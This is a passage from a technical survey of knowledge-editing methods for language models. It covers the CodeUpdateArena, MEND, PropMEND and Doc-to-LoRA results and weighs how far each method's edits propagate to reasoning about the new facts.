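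To measure specificity, Liu and colleagues used 82 problems from HumanEval, a general test of Python programming. SPass@k is the edited model's pass@k on these problems, measured across 25 randomly chosen edits.

### The results in 2024

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of fine-tuning with prepending the documentation to the prompt. The first kind trained the model on the documentation alone. The second trained it on two solved problems that use the target update, each included twice, plus two solved problems about a different, randomly chosen update. They then tested the model on another problem about the target update. Every edit started from the original model.

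| Model | Measure (%) | No edit | Documentation prepended | Fine-tuned on documentation | Fine-tuned on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | UPass@1 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| | SPass@1 | 39.8 | – | 28.8 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v1 | UPass@1 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 |
| | SPass@1 | 49.3 | – | 40.0 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 | UPass@1 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 |
| | SPass@1 | 67.1 | – | 56.4 | 37.3 |
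| GPT-4 | UPass@1 | 2.7 | 34.1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UPass@1 | 2.9 | 58.7 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on the documentation barely helped, just as fine-tuning on definitions had done little in Onoe and colleagues' experiments on Entity Cloze by Date. Fine-tuning on examples worked far better, and for all three open models, which have only about seven billion parameters each, it also beat putting the documentation in the prompt. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the group did not fine-tune, scored higher with the documentation in the prompt than any of the small models did after fine-tuning.

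The gain often came with a drop in general coding ability. DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 lost almost half of its HumanEval score. Training it only on examples of unrelated updates lowered the score about as much, so the particular update isn't the cause. Version 1 of the same model improved from 49.3% to 52.5%, but with five attempts per problem its score fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.4%, which suggests that the model became more consistent and not more capable. Liu and colleagues could not explain why the two versions reacted so differently.

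### Do examples really beat the prompt?

The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models trained on solved problems, while the prompted models got only documentation. A fair test would put the same solved problems in the prompt, but the 2024 experiments don't include that test.

UPass measures a model's preference for the new function as well as its knowledge of it, because the problems avoid naming the package or the change and the model has to choose the function for itself. With the documentation in its prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 solved 50.9% of the problems on the first attempt, but only 11.8% with a program that depended on the update. After fine-tuning on examples, it solved 29.4% with a program that depended on the update, but only 38.7% overall, fewer than the 46.8% it had solved before any edit. For this model, a large part of fine-tuning's advantage is therefore a stronger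 tendency to call the new function, and its programs became less reliable overall. Version 1 provides better evidence for fine-tuning, since it solved 38.3% of the problems overall after fine-tuning, compared with 35.1% when prompted.

An ablation, which changes one ingredient of the training at a time, shows that most of the gain depends on examples of the update itself. It used one problem per update. DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 scored 2.6% without an edit, 12.4% with the documentation prepended and 34.8% after the standard training on examples. When all the examples came from unrelated updates, it still scored 9.6%. It may have learned the style of the updates GPT-4 invented, which often add a simple option with a predictable name, and guessed.

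The results therefore show that a model can use a function call it has seen in examples to solve a new problem. After training on two programs that use `reverse=True`, such as one that ranks athletes and one that sorts invoices, it can write a third. This is more than recitation, but it falls short of propagation in the sense of the 2023 work, because the training text already shows the behaviour that the test requires. Training on the documentation is a closer test of propagation, since the model must work out how to use what it has read. UPass@1 rose by less than half a point with that training.

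### The editors that Liu and colleagues left out

Liu and colleagues had good reasons to expect poor results from ROME, MEMIT and MEND, but they did not test any of the three. They left out ROME and MEMIT because both methods require triples, and a change to a function does not fit that format. MEND doesn't need triples, but it is designed for short answers, typically under ten tokens, and the reference solutions average about 175.

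Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) ran the test in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*. They made 140 artificial changes to Python functions, such as swapping the two arguments of `isinstance`, and applied seven editing methods to three models. Before editing, the models scored 100% under the old rules on new problems that called for a changed function. After an edit, with five attempts, they scored 26% to 55% with ROME, 23% to 58% with MEMIT, and 44% to 57% with MALMEN, a method of the same kind as MEND. Constrained fine-tuning scored higher, at 63% to 68%.

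Many of these successful solutions worked around the changed function. Chhetri and colleagues looked separately at problems where the unedited model had used the function. Constrained fine-tuning solved 38% to 46% of these problems, but only 17% or 18% of them were solved with a correct call to the changed function. When they applied one edit after another to the same model, scores fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and method, even on problems that involved no changed function. CodeUpdateArena tests only one update at a time, so it does not measure this decline.

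Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't easily produce tests for machine-learning functions or for code that needs a web server, and that the benchmark contains only Python and English. They would have preferred software engineers to write the updates, but found in a trial that inventing realistic ones by hand was very difficult. They left out deprecation, where developers tell users to stop using a function, because it requires a model to unlearn something.

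### A gentler method on the same benchmark

The most informative later result on CodeUpdateArena comes from February 2026. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, present a training method called CoRSA. Its loss $\mathcal{L}$ rewards the new answer and also penalises the model for preferring the old one. Training then solves

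$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\phi + \epsilon),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the trainable weights and $\epsilon$ for a small disturbance of size at most $\rho$. At each step the method finds the disturbance that raises the loss most, and adjusts the weights to do well even there. The aim is a solution that small later changes will not undo.

The model was Qwen3-4B. F-Learning, one of the rival methods, first makes the model forget the old knowledge and then teaches the new.

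| Method | UPass@1 (%) | UPass@5 (%) | SPass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 62.8 |
| Documentation prepended | 15.4 | 22.1 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.7 | 27.8 | 58.5 |
| F-Learning | 17.3 | 29.1 | 56.7 |
| CoRSA | 20.4 | 34.5 | 59.2 |

Training again beats prepending, but by at most five points, compared with nearly 18 for DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 in 2024. Training also lowers HumanEval scores much less than it did in 2024, by under four points for CoRSA and about four for ordinary fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times lower than the one in the 2024 experiments, which probably explains part of both differences, though the model is also different.

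### Real libraries

CodeUpdateArena's updates are invented, so they don't show how models cope with changes that developers actually make. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, uses functions and classes that were added or changed between library versions from before December 2023 and recent ones. It keeps a task only if the model fails it three times without help, which left 1,670 tasks from 20 libraries for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A program passes only if it calls the right function.

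They then put different kinds of information in the prompt. The model reached 43.0% with names and parameters alone, 67.2% with usage examples alone, and 71.4% with everything together. For functions that had changed, as in the `argsort` case, examples alone reached 61.2%, barely more than the 58.8% for names and parameters, while the two together reached 71.4%. So examples carry more information than a bare description of the interface, but mainly for entirely new functions. If the same holds for CodeUpdateArena, where every function has changed, the 2024 result came less from the content of the examples than from the practice they gave in calling the function.

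*NovelAPIBench* also includes a test close to the 2024 one. The model trained on two tasks about a function and then attempted a third without documentation. It scored 1.9% after the standard training and 19.5% after longer training, even though the longer training let it solve 97.4% of its training tasks. The untrained model scored 65.6% with full information in its prompt, so prompting beat training, the reverse of the 2024 ranking. The comparison favours prompting somewhat, because the benchmark keeps only tasks that another model could solve with the same information. The training also covered hundreds of functions at once, whereas Liu, Pandit and colleagues had taught one update at a time. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the main 2024 finding depended on weak prompted models and one particular benchmark.

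Other tests on real library versions point to the same difficulty. *CODESYNC* (2025) tried five ways of fine-tuning on real API changes. All five open models improved, but their scores stayed low. In *LibEvoBench* (2026), most models became less accurate on changed functions as the library version got newer, while their accuracy on unchanged functions stayed about the same. Models often use older functions that still run, so no error message reveals the problem.

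Two papers address deprecated functions, which CodeUpdateArena left out. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) treats them as knowledge to remove, and cites a finding that 37.4% of the API calls GPT-3.5 generated were to deprecated functions. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) edits a model only when the model has recommended a deprecated function, then checks whether the correction carries over to other code where the model had made the same mistake.

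### Training models to use the documentation

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) points out that a model may not follow documentation placed in its prompt. To address this problem, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained models to use documentation better instead of storing individual updates in the weights. They collected about 2,000 real changes from release notes, gave the model old code and a description of the change, and used reinforcement learning to reward new code that resembled the correct version.

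They tested the result on a corrected copy of CodeUpdateArena, with the documentation in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 67.3% to 78.7% on the first attempt, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 75.7% without this training. Its score on an extended version of HumanEval fell only from 84.1% to 81.7%. These are plain pass@1 scores, which count workarounds, so they aren't comparable to the UPass figures. *NovelAPIBench* supports the approach with a stricter measure. After fine-tuning on other functions, its model solved 82.8% of the tasks about unfamiliar functions when given their documentation, up from 71.3%, and 2.3% without it.

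## Training a second network to make edits that support reasoning

CodeUpdateArena showed that fine-tuning teaches a model to use a new fact much better when the training text demonstrates how to use it. But someone then has to write demonstrations for every update. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) instead trained a second network once, using questions that require reasoning. That network then turns a plain statement of a new fact into an edit to the model.

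### MEND: correcting the gradient

Fine-tuning a model on a fact involves computing a gradient, which measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and then moving the weights a small step against it. MEND, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, first passes the gradient through a hypernetwork, a network that outputs changes to another network's weights.

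This sounds unaffordable. A weight matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns has a gradient with $d^2$ entries, and in some large models $d$ is about 10,000. The hypernetwork would have to turn 100 million numbers into another 100 million for a single matrix. But for a single token, the gradient is always the product of two vectors:

$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^{\top}.$$

Here $u$ is the input that the matrix received, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. A matrix of this form has rank one, and the two vectors contain everything in it. MEND's hypernetwork therefore takes in 20,000 numbers and returns 20,000, in the form of two new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. When a text has several tokens, MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the results:

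$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\sum_t \tilde\delta_t\,\tilde u_t^{\top},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND also learns. At the start of training the hypernetwork returns its input unchanged, so the first edits are ordinary fine-tuning steps. Training then improves on them by minimising

$$-c\,\log p_{\tilde W}(y \mid x') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\big), \qquad c = 0.1.$$

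The first term rewards the edited model for giving the new answer $y$ to a paraphrase $x'$ of the edited question. For example, if the edited question is "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", the paraphrase might be "Who is the UK PM?". The KL term penalises any change in the model's predictions on an unrelated input $x_{\mathrm{loc}}$, to keep the edit specific.

MEND's edits to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and raised perplexity on other text by a quarter as much. But MEND's training loss doesn't reward edits for generalizing beyond rewordings of the edited fact. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a model learned the name of Mexico's new president and then gave the same name for the vice president.

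### What PropMEND changes

PropMEND keeps this machinery and changes what the hypernetwork learns to do. The inner step, which produces the gradient, trains on a plain text $f$ instead of a question and its answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{inner}} = -\log p_W(f).$$

The outer loss, which trains the hypernetwork, replaces the paraphrase with $P$ questions $q_i$ that need the new fact in combination with other knowledge:

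$$L_{\mathrm{outer}} = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\big).$$

PropMEND also edits lower layers than MEND, which normally changes only the top three. In Llama-3.2-1B, PropMEND changes the top 12 of the 16 layers. Liu and colleagues found that edits to lower layers propagate better, which fits the later finding by Dai and colleagues that models chain facts in their middle layers.

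One training step runs as follows.

1. The model trains on a short text about an invented man, Adam Jacobson, who was born in the US, spent his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. This gives the gradient of the inner loss.
2. The hypernetwork transforms the gradient in each layer it targets. Subtracting the result from the weights gives a temporary edited model.
3. The edited model has to answer "What is the currency of the country that Adam Jacobson was born in?" without seeing the text. The answer, US dollars, appears nowhere in it. If the edited model gives that answer a probability of 0.05 (an invented number), the question's loss is $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.7.
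4. An optimiser adjusts the hypernetwork so that the same gradient would have led to a better edit. The language model returns to its original weights, and the next step uses another text.

Training the hypernetwork typically takes about ten hours. After that, adding a new fact requires only the first two steps and no questions. Applying the hypernetwork to 50 test items added 102 seconds to the running time, compared with 1,442 seconds for full fine-tuning.

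### Answers that are not in the text

The first test used RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). Each edit comes with questions about other facts that should change or stay the same. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, a member of Parliament. The model should now also say that Carminowe's brother is Prince, that one of Prince's siblings is a politician, and that the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Carminowe as a brother. Its answers about who Prince's mother is and whether Tyka Nelson is his sister should stay the same. Cohen and colleagues found that putting the edit in the prompt worked better than any of the weight-editing methods they tried.

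Liu and colleagues noticed that the answer to 32% of their test questions appears word for word in the injected sentence, as in the Paisley Park question. They reported results on these questions separately, since a model can answer them by copying. They trained the hypernetwork on 3,686 edits and tested it on 500 others, using Llama-3.2-1B. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to grade the answers.

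| Method | Answer in the text (%) | Answer not in the text (%) | Facts that should not change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND, trained on the same edits | 63.5 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |
| Prepending | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |

(The last column leaves out questions whose answer is in the injected text.)

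Full fine-tuning and MEND teach the model only to repeat the sentence. PropMEND matches prepending on questions whose answers aren't in the text, but prepending is a weak baseline here. The 1B model answered only 36.7% of the questions correctly even when the answer was in its prompt.

Accuracy on facts that the edit doesn't touch, shown in the last column, rose from 27.7% to 35.4%. This gain is a little suspicious because a sentence about Prince's brother, for example, holds no information about his mother. The hypernetwork's training data included many questions about such untouched facts, so its edits probably also make the model better at answering RippleEdits questions in general.

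### Controlled RippleEdit

A wrong answer on RippleEdits is hard to interpret because many of the questions concern obscure people and places. A model can learn who the new prime minister is and still be unable to name the prime minister's siblings because it never knew them. Liu and colleagues therefore built Controlled RippleEdit, in which the model almost certainly knows the second fact needed to answer, besides the edited one.

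Each item is a short text that links an invented person or company to three well-known entities of the same type, such as countries, languages or historical events. The questions ask about one of the three without naming it, as in the Jacobson example. The group kept only entities and relations that a small model could handle, which left 189 entities and 38 relations (kinds of fact, such as a country's currency). They also gave the model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, some extra training on direct questions like "What is the currency of the US?". It answered 91.2% of these correctly before any edit.

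The researchers trained the hypernetwork on 4,000 items and held out some entities and relations to test whether it generalized. The figures are the percentages of reasoning questions the model answered correctly.

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
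| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 |
| Prepending | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

On familiar material, PropMEND does as well as putting the text in the prompt, while every earlier editor in the comparison does much worse. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the training questions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with paraphrases of the injected facts, as in MEND, the score of a smaller variant that edits five layers fell from 56.7 to 10.6. Moving that variant's edits to the top five layers lowered the score only to 41.2.

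The scaled-up version uses a hypernetwork with 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million and was trained on 30,000 items. It gets almost everything right on familiar material and gains about eight to ten points when either the entities or the relations are new. When both are new, the extra size and data add a tenth of a point.

### Propagation or question patterns?

Every person and company in the test is new, so the hypernetwork cannot have stored anything about them, which supports the case for general propagation. Some of the skill also transfers to new entities and relations. When both were new, PropMEND scored 17.7, compared with 9.1 for the unedited model and 11.2 for the best rival editor, and its lead over each rival passed the group's significance test. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, scoring 18.3 and 19.2 in the hardest case.

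The evidence for learned patterns is stronger. PropMEND lost 46 points between the easiest and the hardest case, while prepending lost only 11, which suggests that the new questions are not much harder in themselves.

The hypernetwork could also have memorised answers to many of the familiar questions. The familiar entities and relations form only about 700 pairs, such as the US and its currency. If each training item has as many questions as each test item, the hypernetwork was trained on each pair more than 25 times. It could have learned to respond to a text mentioning the US with an edit that makes a fixed set of answers (dollars, Washington, English) more likely after the invented name. The model would then answer correctly without recalling anything about the US.

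The score of 98.5 on the combined question also implies that some of the answers come from the hypernetwork and not from the model's own knowledge. If an edit only linked Jacobson to the US and left the model to recall the currency, the model should do no better on the combined question than on the direct one. But the unedited model answered only 91.2% of the direct questions, and even after the scaled-up edits it answered 96.0%.

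Some of the held-out material also closely resembles the training material. One of the seven new relations covers the name of a language's alphabet or script, while a training relation covers the writing system a language uses. The new entities include the giant panda, and the training entities include the panda. The invented texts follow the same 14 templates throughout, so even the hardest test never describes a person's link to a country in an unfamiliar way. The scores on new material may therefore be somewhat inflated.

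PropMEND seems to have learned mainly how to answer the kinds of questions it was trained on, along with a small general skill. It can still be useful to someone who knows in advance which questions people will ask about each new fact.

Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time. A real update would involve many, and MEND's success rate fell from 98% for a single edit to 67% when Mitchell and colleagues applied 125 together. The PropMEND tests also use short answers, and in preliminary trials the method tended to make longer answers worse. The hypernetwork's size is another limitation. Liu and colleagues describe it as equal in size to the model it edits, but the default version for Qwen is about a tenth of Qwen's size, and the version that scored 98.5 is more than twice Qwen's size.

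### Turning a document into an edit

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) combines a hypernetwork with the idea behind the 2023 distillation method, and does without the gradient. Its hypernetwork takes the language model's internal representation of a document $c$ and produces a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix while the original weights stay frozen. Training minimises the context-distillation loss

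$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $H_\phi(c)$ the adapter. Where PropMEND trained on a few thousand texts from 14 templates, Doc-to-LoRA trained on about 3.2 million passages, most of them with ten generated questions each.

One test, 2WikiMultihopQA, uses questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. With an adapter, Gemma-2-2B reached 86% of the score it gets with the text in its prompt, and producing the adapter took 0.2 seconds. Ordinary context distillation on 25 generated questions reached 75% and took almost eight minutes. These results are good evidence that the method is fast. But 2WikiMultihopQA is a weaker test of propagation than PropMEND's Controlled RippleEdit, because the document supplies the facts the model has to combine,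 while PropMEND's questions require it to combine the new fact with something it learned much earlier.

Charakorn and colleagues also found a drawback. When they made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and asked the model questions about unrelated passages that it could not see, its score fell from 0.201 to 0.096. Every training question had been about the document used to make the adapter, and they suspect that the hypernetwork learned to rely on this. PropMEND's KL term is meant to prevent such damage.

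A later comparison separates storing a fact from combining facts. In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (October 2026), Zhong, Wu and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA and a similar method, SHINE, on Qwen3-4B, alongside their own generator, CLIK. They tested recall with passages about fictional entities. SQuAD questions are each about a single passage, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require several facts. F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the reference.

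| Method | Invented facts, accuracy (%) | SQuAD, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 1.3 | 15.1 | 20.7 | 6.5 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 44.9 | 29.6 | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| SHINE | 54.6 | 35.2 | 22.2 | 6.0 |
| CLIK | 67.4 | 46.3 | 28.7 | 12.1 |
| Text in the prompt | 91.4 | 71.1 | 65.2 | 24.5 |

On SQuAD, CLIK closes 56% of the gap between prompting without the text and prompting with it, but it closes only 18% on HotpotQA and 31% on MuSiQue. The F1 scores somewhat understate Doc-to-LoRA's performance, because its retrained version gave long answers that contained most of the right words and many others. Even so, the best of these generators stores facts much better than it supports reasoning with them. The damage to unrelated knowledge was milder here than in the original tests. With a Doc-to-LoRA adapter, the model kept 95.6% of its accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

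### Does scale help with what is new?

PropMEND is weakest when both the entity and the relation are new. In *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov seem at first to offer a remedy. They report that hypernetworks generalise to unseen entities and relations, and that larger ones do so better. They trained hypernetworks with 167 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 1.25 million questions, each requiring a chain of one to four Wikidata facts. For each training question, the hypernetwork normally receives four facts, only one of them from the chain, and produces an adapter for a frozen Qwen2.5 model.

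They fitted curves of the form $\mathcal{L} = a x^{b}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $x$ is either the width of the hypernetwork or the size of the language model. On subject areas held out of training, $b$ was −0.100 for hypernetwork width and −0.184 for language model size, so doubling the width lowers the loss by about 7% and doubling the model size lowers it by about 12%. Full fine-tuning improved with model size at almost the same rate on these questions (−0.183). When the questions were reworded, the hypernetwork improved faster with model size than fine-tuning did (−0.107 compared with −0.069).

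As in PropMEND, the hypernetwork receives only one fact from the chain, so the rest of a longer chain has to come from somewhere else, such as the language model's own knowledge. The set-up otherwise differs too much from PropMEND's to settle the matter. Dhankhar and colleagues state that they do not consider knowledge editing. They teach a fixed body of real facts, some of which the model may already know, whereas PropMEND's test facts are invented.

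The held-out areas are philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, and the unadapted model was already about five points more accurate on these than on the average training area. A falling loss on them may partly reflect what the model knew beforehand, especially since the largest gains came from using a larger language model. The split is also by subject area, not by relation, so a common relation such as place of birth could appear in both the training and held-out areas. The study reports loss, and a fall in loss doesn't show how many questions about a new fact a model would get right.

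Liu and colleagues' scaling experiment is more direct evidence. In it, scores on the hardest case rose from 17.7 to 17.8 on Qwen and from 18.3 to 20.9 on Llama-3.2-1B. The experiment used a larger hypernetwork and more training examples, but it didn't test a wider range of relations because the added examples were more of the same material. PropMEND trained on 31 relations, while Dhankhar and colleagues drew on a database with 822. Training PropMEND on hundreds of relations and testing it on invented facts would show whether more variety improves results on the hardest case more than scaling did.
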